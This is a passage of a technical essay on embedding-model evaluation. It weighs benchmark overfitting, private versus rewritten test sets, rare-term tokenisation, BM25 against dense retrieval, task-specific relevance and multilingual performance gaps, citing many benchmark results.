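A comparison of two models can test for overfitting even when the difficulty of each benchmark is unknown. Bge-en-icl and e5-mistral-7b-instruct share a language model and differ mainly in the training that turned it into an embedding model. In Tang and Yang's results, bge-en-icl leads by 5.04 points on MTEB but trails by 1.66 on FinMTEB, a swing of 6.70 points.

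If bge-en-icl had trained on many more of MTEB's datasets than E5-mistral-7b-instruct, that would easily explain the swing, because its MTEB score would include gains specific to those datasets that would vanish on FinMTEB. E5-mistral-7b-instruct had few such gains to lose. Its 95% figure is for the newer English benchmark, while its score of 66.63 is from the older one. Its training data may have overlapped somewhat more with the older benchmark, but most of that benchmark was probably new to it as well.

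The comparison is incomplete without information about bge-en-icl's training data. Tang and Yang's table of results lists the language model behind each embedding model, but not the data used to fine-tune it. Training sets would be an unlikely cause if bge-en-icl's zero-shot score were near 95%, but a likely one if it were much lower.

The 5.04-point lead of bge-en-icl, averaged over 56 datasets, is a total of 282 points. If training on a dataset's training set adds 16 points to the score on that dataset, then to explain the lead, bge-en-icl would need to have used the training sets of about 18 more datasets than its rival did. That is far more than the four that most developers use, but MTEB has enough training sets to make it possible. Luck in selecting the best version can't account for the lead, since even 1,000 tries would add less than two points.

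The financial side of the swing is less certain. FinMTEB weights its seven task types equally, so if the two models tied on six of them, a 12-point deficit on the seventh would be enough to put bge-en-icl 1.66 points behind. Its lower rank could therefore come from a weakness in one kind of task.

If bge-en-icl's MTEB score is inflated, much of its nine-point drop on finance comes from that inflation and is weak evidence that the model handles financial text poorly. E5-mistral-7b-instruct, whose training data overlaps little with the newer MTEB, lost less than two points.

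### Wikipedia and news in the same languages

A cleaner test would change only the source of the text and keep the same languages and task. Yu, Merrick and colleagues (2024), in *Arctic-Embed 2.0*, come close to this with two multilingual search collections. MIRACL consists of Wikipedia articles and has a widely used training set. CLEF consists of news articles from a 2000 to 2003 test suite and has no training set. The MIRACL scores below cover English, French, Spanish and German, and the CLEF scores also cover Italian.

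| Model | MIRACL | CLEF | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-Embed 2.0 large | 55.8 | 54.1 | −1.7 |
| Arctic-Embed 2.0 medium | 55.2 | 53.4 | −1.8 |
| gte-multilingual-base | 52.3 | 47.9 | −4.4 |
| multilingual-e5-base | 50.9 | 43.2 | −7.7 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 54.0 | 43.1 | −10.9 |
| bge-m3 | 56.8 | 41.0 | −15.8 |

Bge-m3 has the best score on MIRACL, which uses Wikipedia text, and the worst on CLEF, which uses news articles. It leads the large Arctic model by one point on MIRACL but trails it by 13 on CLEF. The large multilingual E5 model scores three points higher than the smaller one on MIRACL but no higher on CLEF, so its extra parameters did not help on news articles.

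Yu and colleagues suggest that the weaker models may have overfitted to MIRACL or to Wikipedia. But they also trained their own models on MIRACL's training set, and those models' scores barely fell, so such training is not enough to cause a large drop. The zero-shot score would not show this difference, because training on MIRACL would lower it equally for all these models.

Yu and colleagues work for Snowflake, which makes the Arctic models, and they chose and ran the test. But OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Voyage Multilingual 2 both scored higher than the Arctic models on CLEF, at 56.5 and 56.9, so the test does not simply favour Snowflake's models. Training on news may have helped Arctic. In one of the team's experiments, the Spanish and German training texts came from CC News, a public archive of news articles. If the released models were also trained on that archive, CLEF was closer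 to their training data than it seems. However, Multilingual E5 was also trained on multilingual news and still did badly.

A model can also look overfitted when a competitor runs it incorrectly. Many embedding models expect a short prefix such as "query:" before the text, and some need other settings. Chung and colleagues report that BGE models did much worse on MTEB than their developers had claimed until the benchmark's maintainers added support for prefixes. Developers usually use the right settings for their published scores, but a rival who runs the model on a new test may not, so the model can score lower there even if it isn't overfitted.

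### RTEB and its private datasets

A benchmark that developers cannot download would avoid most of these problems, because nobody could train on it or test 100 versions of a model on it without asking. The Retrieval Embedding Benchmark (RTEB), released in a trial version in October 2025, applies this idea to search in law, finance, healthcare and code. Hugging Face's announcement lists 20 open datasets and 13 private ones. Only the MTEB maintainers can use the private datasets, so they run the models on them, and they have promised not to publish any model trained on this data. According to the announcement, a model that does much worse on the private datasets than on the open ones is probably overfitted.

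Many of the texts in the private datasets come from public sources. One of the financial datasets comes from TAT-QA, a public collection of questions about financial tables and text. Another combines 1,300 pairs written by GPT-3.5 with two public collections, one of which is FiQA, the financial questions in BEIR. The Japanese code questions come from a public programming challenge, and the French court decisions from a government archive. The maintainers keep secret which texts they chose and how they paired them, but a developer who legitimately trained on FiQA has still trained on material close to one of the private tests.

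Octen, a team that develops embedding models, published a copy of the RTEB leaderboard that still includes the private scores. The table shows some of the 18 models that have both:

| Model | Open datasets | Private datasets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 79.5 | 81.6 | +2.0 |
| voyage-3-large | 74.3 | 82.8 | +8.4 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | 73.1 | 78.4 | +5.3 |
| Gemini Embedding | 72.2 | 80.8 | +8.6 |
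| GritLM-7B | 61.9 | 73.9 | +12.0 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 58.1 | 66.9 | +8.9 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 54.8 | 68.6 | +13.8 |
| Arctic-Embed 2.0 large | 54.0 | 70.8 | +16.8 |
| bge-m3 | 52.2 | 67.3 | +15.1 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 50.9 | 70.9 | +20.0 |

Hugging Face wrote that some models dropped notably on the private datasets, but all 18 models in this copy score higher on them, by 10 points on average. The private tests are probably easier. In the Japanese and French legal datasets, for example, the task is to find a document from its title, and many models have trained on title-document pairs. The raw difference in scores therefore can't show whether models are overfitted, and only comparisons between models are informative.

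Octen cites its similar scores on open and private data as proof that its models don't overfit. Since the average model gains 10 points on the private datasets, a gain of only two is more of a warning sign. Octen built its models on the Qwen3 series and trained them on artificial data for RTEB's four fields and all 20 of its languages. Octen-Embedding-8B scores 6.4 points higher than Qwen3 Embedding 8B on the open datasets and 3.2 points higher on the private ones. Aiming at the benchmark seems to have brought a real improvement, about half as large as the open scores suggest. (High scores also leave less room to gain, but voyage-3-large gained 8.4 points and ended up higher.)

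The two halves of RTEB also differ in language. Seven of the 13 private datasets are in German, French or Japanese, while most of the open ones are in English. A commenter on the announcement noticed that English-only models tended to do worse on the private datasets and multilingual models better. In a second comparison between models built on Mistral 7B, NV-Embed-v2 leads e5-mistral-7b-instruct by 7.2 points on the open datasets and trails by 4.0 on the private ones, an even larger swing than bge-en-icl's. Either overfitting or weaker performance in German and Japanese would explain this swing.

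The 18 models rank similarly on the open and private datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.83. If overfitting were the main reason for high open scores, the models' order should have changed much more on the private datasets. The private scores also weaken the contrast between Wikipedia and news. The large Arctic model leads bge-m3 by 3.5 points on the private datasets, where the MTEB maintainers ran the tests, compared with 13 points on CLEF.

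Two models with similar scores on open data can still differ on private data. Stephantul compared two small multilingual models that give each word the same vector in every context, which makes them very fast. They scored 47.23 and 47.24 on MTEB and 23.2 and 24.5 on RTEB's open datasets, but 36.6 and 43.7 on its private ones. The weaker model was trained to reproduce a larger model's vectors, while the stronger one was trained directly on pairs of sentences. Stephantul had expected the first method to work better on unfamiliar data.

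### Why MTEB withdrew the private scores

In 2026, MTEB removed scores on private datasets from the RTEB leaderboard. Its code now ranks models by the open datasets alone, and a comment in the code links the change to a complaint on GitHub (issue 3902). The complaint, which Octen says it filed, was that some competitors had access to the private datasets. According to Octen, members of the MTEB team acknowledged that this gave those competitors a structural advantage. The leaderboard page still describes the removal as temporary.

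Octen had something to gain, since its largest model leads voyage-3-large by 5.2 points on the open datasets but trails it by 1.2 on the private ones. Octen also argues that some models' advantage is concentrated in the private datasets. This pattern is weak evidence of cheating, because easier tests and more German, French and Japanese text would also favour some models.

The complaint doesn't depend on proof of cheating, though, because a developer who can see the private datasets may be influenced by them unintentionally, for instance when deciding which kinds of training data to collect. A private test protects against overfitting only if its holders have no competing model, or if everyone else can be sure that they keep the test separate from their model development. Without the private scores, RTEB has the same weakness as MTEB, because developers can download everything that counts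 towards the ranking and optimise for it.

### Rewriting the test texts

Researchers can also get unfamiliar test data by rewriting an existing benchmark. If a model does well because it was trained on the benchmark's exact sentences, its score should fall when those sentences are reworded but keep their meaning.

For PTEB, Frank and Afli used the language model Gemma 3 to paraphrase nine English sentence-similarity datasets from MTEB. They repeated this six times with different random settings and tested five embedding models. Scores fell by 3.9 points on average, with drops ranging from 1.7 points for EmbeddingGemma to 5.1 for mxbai-embed-large. The models' ranking did not change, but some of the gaps shrank. Qwen3 Embedding 8B's lead over e5-mistral-7b-instruct fell from 3.5 points on the original sentences to 1.1 on the paraphrases.

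Some of the drop in scores may come from the paraphrases. Other language models rated their similarity to the originals between 4.2 and 4.7 out of 5, so the meaning sometimes shifted a little. If paraphrasing changes the meaning of one sentence in a pair, the pair's original similarity rating is no longer quite right, and even a perfect model would lose points.

A year later, Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, extended the method to 16 models, 32 datasets and 42 languages. Besides paraphrasing, Gemma 3 now changed the style of texts, expanded or shortened them, and translated them. Some translations went into another language and back, some put all the texts into one new language, and some put each text into a different language. Human raters judged 800 of the English rewrites and gave them 4.1 out of 5 for quality. The table shows the average change in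 score:

| Comparison | English datasets | Multilingual datasets |
|---|---|---|
| All models, all rewrites | −8.4 | −2.0 |
| All models, without changes of language | −4.6 | −2.7 |
| The same four multilingual models, all rewrites | −5.0 | −1.5 |
| The same four models, without changes of language | −4.4 | −2.3 |
| Only datasets a model is not known to have trained on | −8.8 | −2.1 |

Nearly half of the English drop comes from rewrites that change the language. An English-only model will fail on a test that has become partly Arabic, whether or not it is overfitted. Without those rewrites, the English drop is 4.6 points, similar to the 3.9-point drop in PTEB.

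The last row leaves out the datasets that the models trained on. Without them, the average drop from rewriting rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.8 points on English data and from 2.0 to 2.1 on multilingual data. If the models had memorised the wording of those datasets, rewriting should have hurt them most there, and leaving them out should have made the drop smaller. Models seem to be sensitive to wording in general, whether or not they trained on the dataset.

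This is good evidence against memorised wording as the main cause of high scores, but it doesn't rule out other forms of overfitting. A model trained on HotpotQA's training set has learned which passages count as a match there, and it can still use that knowledge when the questions are paraphrased. Leaked test items may well help with reworded tests too, because in the experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, reworded copies of the puzzles raised the score on the originals about as much as exact copies did. A version selected for its high MTEB score could also keep much of its advantage, because the rewritten tests have the same tasks and labels. The restriction also relies on MTEB's records of training data, which depend on what developers have disclosed.

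The larger drop on English data could mean that English scores are more inflated than others, which would exaggerate the losses outside English. Frank and Afli tested this by running the same models on one similarity dataset and its German translation. Rewriting the text lowered scores by 14.9 points in English and 10.2 in German, or by 7.7 and 6.1 for multilingual models alone. The difference between the English and German drops roughly indicates how much of the English advantage depends on familiar wording. For multilingual models it is about two points, whereas they lost between 16 and 30 points on the African health articles.

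Overfitting can inflate a model's general score, which makes the drop to another benchmark look larger, but it doesn't usually make the other score low. Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B's average of 6.6 in cross-lingual search on XTREME-UP would be just as bad if its MTEB score were ten points lower. Training for general search can damage a skill the model already had, as it did with E5 on finance questions. But E5 lost only about five points there, much too little to explain why Qwen3 almost never finds the right passage on XTREME-UP.

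## Do the models lack the field's vocabulary, or its idea of relevance?

Overfitting can explain why a model's general score is too high, but not why the model fails to find a useful precedent or text about a rare disease. One common explanation for these failures is that the field's terms were too rare in the training data for the model to produce good vectors for them. Another is that the model represents the terms well enough but still ranks the wrong documents first, because its training pairs were matched by a different standard of relevance.

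Both could be true of the same model, but they predict different results:

| | Missing vocabulary | Different idea of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Where the losses appear | on texts with rare terms, whatever the task | on particular tasks, even if every word is common |
| How BM25 compares | better than the model, because it matches rare words exactly | no better, if matching texts share few words |
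| What helps | more text containing the terms, or a tokeniser that keeps them whole | pairs that show the right kind of match, even if they contain none of the terms in the test |

### How a rare term becomes a poor vector

Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a tokeniser's list of tokens, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text, until the list is full. Frequent words end up as single tokens, and rarer words stay in pieces. The tokeniser of ModernBERT, a recent language model, splits "centimetres" into "cent", "imet" and "res" but keeps the American spelling "centimeters" as one token (Geng and Yang, 2026, *Why Advanced Encoders Lag on Sparse Retrieval?*).

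Each token has a starting vector, which training adjusts mainly when the token occurs in the text. "Cent" also occurs in text about money, so its vector partly reflects money. "Imet" occurs in few words, so its vector gets little training. The transformer's layers then have to combine the three pieces of "centimetres" into a representation of length, which they can learn to do because the word is common. The name of a new drug or an industrial solvent may have appeared only a few times in training, so its representation will depend largely on what the pieces mean elsewhere. Splitting a word therefore need not do any harm if that combination of pieces appeared often enough in training. The SMILES strings in ChemTEB are an extreme case, because the models had hardly been trained on that notation.

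Pooling adds a second problem, because averaging token vectors can hide small but important differences. Suppose two hospital notes of 100 tokens are identical except for the name of a drug, which takes up three tokens. For simplicity, assume every token vector has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. The two averaged vectors have a cosine similarity of 97/100 = 0.97. If the texts were only 20 tokens long, the same difference would lower the similarity to 17/20 = 0.85. This is one reason to cut long documents into short passages before embedding them. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the same effect in documents with several themes, where the dominant themes dilute the details.

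In a real model, each token's vector depends on the tokens around it, so the model can learn to adjust the vectors of words near a drug's name according to which drug it is. It will learn this only if its training pairs reward it for telling such notes apart.

BM25 has neither problem. It weights each shared word by its inverse document frequency, which is roughly ln(*N*/*n*) for a word that occurs in *n* of *N* documents. In a million notes, a drug name that occurs in ten has a weight of ln(100,000) = 11.5, and a word like "patient" that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.7, so one match on the drug name counts about as much as sixteen matches on words that common.

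### Rare names in dense retrieval

By 2021, dense retrieval had overtaken BM25 on popular question-answering tests. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, found that this success was narrow. They turned facts from the database Wikidata into simple questions of 24 types, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?", and gave them to DPR, an early dense model trained on Natural Questions. The scores show how often the first 20 passages included one with the answer:

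| Questions | BM25 | DPR | DPR after training on this type of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 80.1 | – |
| All 24 types, average | 72.0 | 49.7 | – |
| Where was X born? | 75.3 | 25.4 | 73.9 |
| Where is the headquarters of X? | 85.0 | 70.0 | 84.0 |
| Who was X created by? | 72.6 | 54.1 | 80.0 |

As the vocabulary explanation predicts, DPR did well on names that are common in Wikipedia and much worse on rare ones, while BM25's performance depended less on how common a name was.

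The last column is harder to explain this way. Sciavolino and colleagues trained DPR further on up to 8,000 facts of one type, whose names and answers shared no tokens with those in the test. The test names were therefore as unfamiliar as before, yet DPR now roughly matched BM25, and did better on one type. This worked even when the training questions were worded differently from the test questions.

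Most of the improvement on birthplaces came from the passage vectors. Before the extra training, the vectors of passages that give someone's birthplace lay close together, so a query vector could hardly single one out. Training only the part of DPR that embeds passages raised the score from 25.4 to 72.8, while training only the part that embeds questions raised it to 45.4. DPR seems to have been able to represent unfamiliar names, but hadn't learned that the name distinguishes one such passage from another. But training on birthplaces raised DPR's average over all 24 types only to 56.2, and lowered its score on Natural Questions to 62.8.

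*Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) supports the view that dense vectors can carry rare names. It describes a dense model trained to imitate BM25, which scored between 68 and 69 on the same questions without any training on them. BM25 scored 71 and a version of DPR trained on several datasets scored 57. (These averages weight the question types slightly differently.)

All of these models are small and old by today's standards, but *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf retrieval models still have blind spots for particular entities, and that a simple classifier can predict which ones. According to *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026), earlier work improved retrieval for less frequent entities by supplying outside knowledge about them. That result favours the vocabulary explanation, because the method added information about the entities without changing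 what counts as a match.

### Does a tokeniser made for chemistry help?

If splitting is the problem, a tokeniser that keeps more of a field's terms whole should improve search. Geng and Yang tested this in chemistry, though with learned sparse retrieval, not dense retrieval. A sparse model gives each document a weight for every entry in the tokeniser's list, most of them zero, and search then works much like keyword search with learned weights. The tokeniser matters more here than in dense retrieval because the system matches queries to documents by these entries.

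Geng and Yang built five tokenisers of different sizes from chemistry text, fitted each to ModernBERT with a short round of further training, and then fine-tuned every version on 200,000 pairs of chemistry queries and documents. They tested them on the chemistry questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, the same two retrieval datasets as in ChemTEB. The scores are nDCG@10, averaged over five runs:

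| Tokeniser | Tokens per word, HotpotQA | Score, HotpotQA | Tokens per word, Natural Questions | Score, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 50,000 entries | 1.36 | 52.6 | 1.33 | 27.1 |
| Chemistry, 10,000 | 1.53 | 69.0 | 1.49 | 41.2 |
| Chemistry, 20,000 | 1.40 | 72.0 | 1.38 | 34.2 |
| Chemistry, 30,000 | 1.35 | 68.8 | 1.33 | 32.9 |
| Chemistry, 40,000 | 1.32 | 75.6 | 1.31 | 32.2 |
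| Chemistry, 50,000 | 1.30 | 73.7 | 1.30 | 30.7 |

All five chemistry tokenisers beat the original by a wide margin, but splitting words less can't be the main reason. The smallest one splits words more than the original and still scores 14 to 16 points higher. On Natural Questions, the chemistry tokenisers that split words most do best.

Geng and Yang attribute this to the larger number of rare tokens in a longer list, whose vectors get little training. Keeping "dichloromethane" whole would avoid misleading pieces, but the resulting token would rarely appear in the training data. A smaller list splits the word into pieces that occur in many other chemical names, which may be the better choice with only 200,000 training pairs.

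The large gain over the original could come from two other changes, the extra training and the removal of capital letters. ModernBERT's tokeniser treats "Token" and "token" as different entries, which a sparse model has to learn to connect. On general English text, extra training alone did not improve ModernBERT's sparse retrieval score (47.7 before, 47.5 after), but switching to an existing lower-case vocabulary raised it to 52.4. Removing capitals therefore looks like the more important cause, and it has little to do with chemistry.

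Dense retrieval probably wouldn't gain as much. With its original tokeniser, ModernBERT scored 47.7 at sparse retrieval, below the older BERT's 50.6, but 44.2 at dense retrieval, above BERT's 42.1. ModernBERT also had more and newer training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tokeniser. It does show that a dense model can improve even with a vocabulary poorly suited to sparse retrieval.

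### When BM25 wins

Source code is full of rare terms, because programmers invent names for functions and variables. If dense models handle rare terms badly, BM25 should do well there, yet benchmarks usually show code embedding models far ahead. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, investigated why. Given a description of a software change, a system had to find the files that the change edited. The table shows how far an embedding model for code led BM25, in points of nDCG@10:

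| Descriptions | BM25 on short chunks | BM25 on whole files | BM25 on whole files, with added identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated issue reports | +12.1 | +3.4 | −8.1 |
| Programmers' own text, 2022 | +19.1 | +12.5 | −6.2 |
| Programmers' own text, 2023 | +12.8 | +8.9 | −5.9 |
| Programmers' own text, 2026 | +15.2 | +5.9 | −5.4 |

Much of the embedding models' lead over BM25 in the first column comes from the test set-up. Many comparisons give both methods the same short chunks, which embedding models need because they cut off long inputs, but BM25 works better on whole files.

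For the last column, a language model read each description and listed function names, error terms and other identifiers that the code might contain. Xue and colleagues added these to the BM25 query, and BM25 moved ahead in all four sets, though only the lead on curated reports was statistically clear. Adding the same words to the embedding model's query raised its score by 3 to 7 points, compared with 12 to 21 for BM25. This suggests that BM25 had trailed mainly because the query lacked the right words.

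For one change to the data library pandas, which method did better depended on how the query was worded. With a curated description of the problem that used the code's own terms, BM25 ranked the right file first and the embedding model ranked it seventh. With the programmer's original title, the embedding model ranked the file first and BM25 ranked it eighth, because the words "DOC" and "docs" in the title led BM25 to documentation files.

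Xue and colleagues also sorted queries by how rare the rarest word shared by the query and the right file was. The embedding model beat whole-file BM25 by 12.5 points in the quarter of queries where that word was most common, and trailed by 4.6 points in the quarter where that word was rarest. The vocabulary explanation predicts this pattern. But the correlation across individual queries is weak (−0.12), and although a preregistered test on other software projects showed a difference in the same direction, it could be due to chance.

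The embedding model also used the rarer words. When Xue and colleagues replaced the five rarest shared words with made-up strings, its score fell by between a third and almost half. Most of these words were fairly ordinary, so replacing them may also have removed part of the description's meaning.

Outside code, BM25 does best when a query repeats the document's rare words and the dense model has not trained on similar queries. Geng and Yang trained dense versions of BERT and ModernBERT on MS MARCO, where both scored 32.9 on reciprocal rank and BM25 scored 18.4. On 13 BEIR datasets the two models had not trained on, they scored 42.1 and 44.2 on nDCG@10, and BM25 scored 43.7. *RARE* (2026) finds that dense models beat BM25 across several fields, but by less in finance, law and patents, where the documents repeat much of the same text.

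BM25 does worst when the query and the text use different words. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) built a test from short texts about what people like, then replaced the word for each liked thing with a synonym, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25 lost 89% of its score and Qwen3 Embedding lost 39%.

For a company with specialised documents, running both BM25 and an embedding model is usually safer than choosing one. BM25 beat the embedding model on more than a fifth of Xue and colleagues' queries, but none of the classifiers or language models they tried could predict which ones. Merging the two ranked lists raised the score on held-out test queries from 53.3 for the embedding model alone to 55.1.

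### The same financial words, two different tasks

In finance, the bag-of-words baseline beat every neural model at sentence similarity. If the neural models did badly because they don't know financial terms, they should struggle with financial search as well. The results from Tang and Yang show the opposite:

| Model | Sentence similarity | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 48.5 | 20.8 |
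| BERT, without contrastive training | 37.9 | 2.1 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5, built on BERT | 34.0 | 64.6 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 38.0 | 67.5 |
| voyage-3-large | 41.5 | 74.6 |

Contrastive training turned BERT, which was useless for search, into the good search model bge-large-en-v1.5, but the similarity score fell by four points. The comparison is not exact, because the BERT in the table is smaller than the one inside bge-large-en-v1.5. General training pairs seem to teach a skill that financial search needs but the similarity task does not.

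An invented example shows why the two tasks conflict. Last year a company wrote, "We expect to meet our debt payments." This year it writes, "We may fail to meet our debt payments." Someone searching for "Can the company pay its debts?" wants both sentences, so a good search model places both close to the query. An analyst comparing the two reports needs a model that places the sentences far apart, so that the change is easy to detect.

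The geometry does not allow both. If two vectors each have a cosine similarity of $c$ to the same query, their similarity to each other is at least

$$2c^2-1$$

as long as $c$ is positive. With $c$ = 0.9, the two sentences have a similarity of at least 0.62, even though they say opposite things. The better the model serves the search, the less room it has to separate them for the analyst.

Counting words does not solve the analyst's problem either. The two sentences have seven and eight words and share six, so their bag-of-words similarity is 6/√(7 × 8) = 0.80. "We are confident of repaying our loans on time" means much the same as the first sentence, but their similarity is only 0.25. The baseline's lead must come from other kinds of pairs. Companies often reuse last year's text with a few changes, and the number of changed words may then roughly indicate how much the meaning changed.

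Tang and Yang blame standard phrases and specialised terms instead, but they did not test either cause. Removing the standard phrases and scoring the models again would be a simple test of the first. The similarity scores also come from only two English datasets, so the result may reflect those datasets more than finance.

### When a match shares neither words nor topic

A lawyer looking for a precedent often needs texts that look unrelated to the case. Suppose a tenant's dog has bitten a visitor, and the landlord knew the dog was dangerous. A useful precedent could concern a shopkeeper who knew a shelf was loose and did nothing before it fell on a customer. Both cases depend on whether someone who controls a building must act on a known danger. A web page on what to do after a dog bite shares more words with the lawyer's query, but the lawyer can't cite it as a precedent.

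Training on web pairs teaches a model to rank a web page about dog bites above a precedent about a falling shelf when the query is a dog-bite case. In the training data, a forum question about a dog bite is paired with an answer about dog bites. If a text about a falling shelf is in the same batch, the contrastive loss treats it as a wrong passage and pushes it away from the question. The model can therefore rank the precedent low even if it handles every legal term in both cases correctly. This training may also explain why every model did much worse on patent citations between classes of technology than on citations within a class.

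BRIGHT, a 2024 benchmark, tests matches of this kind. *QReason* (2026) describes it as 1,384 real queries whose link to the right document depends on reasoning. *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) lists twelve parts, including biology, economics, psychology, programming and mathematics. In one part, each query is a programming puzzle, and the relevant documents are other puzzles that call for the same technique.

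BM25 scores only 14.5 on BRIGHT, about a third of its score on BEIR. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space*, write that embedding models which do well on MTEB also struggle with it. Models developed for such queries do better:

- ReasonIR-8B scores 24.4, RaDeR 25.5 and DIVER-Retriever 28.9, according to Liu and colleagues.
- BGE-Reasoner-8B scores 33.8 in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026).
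- Diver, which also prompts a language model, averages 37.2 in *RICE-PO* (2026), with scores between 17 and 60 on the twelve parts.

BM25's low score fits the relevance explanation, since exact word matching should help if rare terms are the main obstacle. The gains from training on reasoning queries fit it too. But even a score of 37 is low, perhaps partly because the queries are hard. Working out which theorem would solve a problem takes knowledge and inference, and a model with the right idea of relevance could still fail at it.

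Learning a new idea of relevance also takes more than a few examples. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, fine-tuned Qwen3 Embedding 4B on 70% of the BRIGHT queries. The model then found 98% of the relevant documents for those queries, but only 25% for the other queries in the same categories. With about 80 training queries per category on average, it had mostly memorised the answers. Liu and colleagues trained a model on almost 5,000 queries from a separate collection, rewarding it directly for good rankings, and report consistent improvements on BRIGHT.

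A newer test, OBLIQ-Bench, covers a kind of mismatch that BRIGHT doesn't. Its queries are about a text's stance, intent or irony, which similarity of topic doesn't reveal.

### Can an instruction fix the mismatch?

In models such as Qwen3 Embedding, users can specify what counts as a match by putting a task instruction before the query, for example "find cases that rest on the same legal principle". The instruction does not change the document vectors, so it can help only if those vectors already contain the distinction relevant to the task.

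In the 2021 experiments with DPR, training only the question side had the same restriction. It achieved less than half of the possible gain on questions about birthplaces, but about three quarters on questions about who created something. How much changing the query can help seems to depend on the task.

There is little direct evidence on whether instructions help, and it is mixed. In telecommunications, instructions improved results on source code but worsened them on technical specifications. On the test about people's likes, Weller and colleagues found that Promptriever, a model trained on a wide variety of instructions, did better than other single-vector models but was still far from solving the test. They suggest that the varied training led the model to use more of the embedding space.

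Three of the models that Tang and Yang tested on financial text were trained to follow instructions. They scored 37 to 38 on sentence similarity, no better than BERT without contrastive training. This is only indirect evidence, since it does not compare the same model with and without an instruction.

A more reliable fix is to have a second model, called a cross-encoder, process the query and each candidate document together. It can compare individual words and detect a negation, which a comparison of two finished vectors may miss. Shah and colleagues point out that a cross-encoder is too slow to run on a whole collection, so systems use it to reorder the top results. It can't recover a precedent that the embedding model left out of them.

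### Is one vector enough?

Weller and colleagues prove that a single vector per document cannot serve every possible search. Suppose that for every set of $k$ documents out of $n$, some query must rank exactly those $k$ first, with a gap in similarity of at least $2\gamma$ before the next document. Then the vectors need at least

$$d\ge\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

numbers each, where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of such sets. For a million documents and a gap of 0.2, this gives 425 numbers for sets of 100 documents and 3,296 for sets of 1,000, which is more than the 3,072 in Gemini Embedding 2. To see how real models cope, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, the test about people's likes. Its 1,000 queries, such as "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?", each have two correct answers among 50,000 short texts, and together they cover nearly every pair of 46 people. BM25 was almost perfect,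 while leading embedding models struggled to put even 20% of the right texts in their first 100 results. Training a model on similar questions barely helped.

The theorem does not explain why specialised text is harder, because it applies equally to recipes and court decisions, and LIMIT uses everyday words. Specialised search would suffer more only if its users asked for more unusual combinations of documents, which is possible but not something the theorem addresses. Most of the failure on LIMIT doesn't come from the theorem either. Vectors of 12 numbers are enough for a version with just the 46 relevant texts, yet models with thousands of numbers per vector still failed on it. Wikum and colleagues used the known answers to calculate the best query vector for each query in 20 datasets from BRIGHT, BEIR and LIMIT. On nearly all of the datasets, these ideal vectors found at least 95% of the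 relevant documents, while the models' own query vectors rarely found more than half. The high figure is partly guaranteed, since a query vector identical to a document's vector will always rank that document first. But it means that the low scores on these benchmarks come mainly from what the models have learned, rather than from having too few numbers in each vector.

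## Why does one model serve some languages worse than others?

Someone who searches in Swahili for everyday health advice uses no specialised terms and wants the same kind of answer as someone who searches in English, yet often gets worse results. Missing vocabulary and a different idea of relevance can't explain most of that gap. There are four other candidates:

- The model trained on too little text in the language, or on poor text.
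- The model is too small for the number of languages it covers, so they compete for its parameters.
- The tokeniser cuts some languages into many more pieces than others.
- The vectors encode a text's language as well as its meaning, so a relevant document in another language looks less similar to the query.

These causes are hard to separate, because a language with little text on the web usually also has few entries in the tokeniser's list.

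### The amount of training text

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 multilingual models with fewer than 600 million parameters on more than 275 languages. Each test item starts with an English sentence, such as "The doctor believes the treatment works", and its translation into another language. A program then edits the English sentence to change its meaning, here to "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". The model passes if it rates the translation as more similar to the original sentence than to the edited one, so guessing would score 50%.

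Accuracy was higher in languages with more text in CC-100, a web collection that roughly represents what many of these models trained on. The rank correlation was 0.77 on a test set covering 200 languages and 0.73 on another covering 275. For gte-multilingual-base, whose developers publish the amount of training data for each language, accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of contrastive training pairs (0.62 to 0.68, depending on the test set) than with the amount of text used to pretrain the language model (0.34 to 0.55).

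*AfrIFact* found no such correlation across its ten African languages. But all ten have little text compared with German or Spanish, so the test covers only a small part of the range of text volumes.

An experiment in Amharic comes closer to showing cause. Alemneh, Mekonnen and de Rijke (2026), in *The Multilingual Curse at the Retrieval Layer*, fine-tuned two multilingual models on Amharic search pairs and compared them with a model that had trained only on Amharic from the start. The scores are mean reciprocal rank over the first ten results:

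| Method | Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma | 300 million | 44.8 | 71.8 |
| Harrier, smallest version | 270 million | 57.6 | 76.0 |
| Amharic-only model | 110 million | – | 77.4 |
| BM25 | – | 61.2 | – |

Fine-tuning closed 18.4 points of Harrier's 19.8-point gap with the Amharic-only model, and 27.0 points of EmbeddingGemma's 32.6-point gap. It changed neither the models' tokenisers nor their size, so those can't account for most of either gap.

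Some of the gain probably comes from learning this particular task rather than Amharic, because the training and test pairs come from the same sources and many match a news headline with its article. Alemneh and colleagues emphasise a larger remaining gap between these models and their best Amharic model, which scored 80.3. Some of that model's lead comes from storing a vector for every token instead of one per passage.

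### What longer training on European text did to other languages

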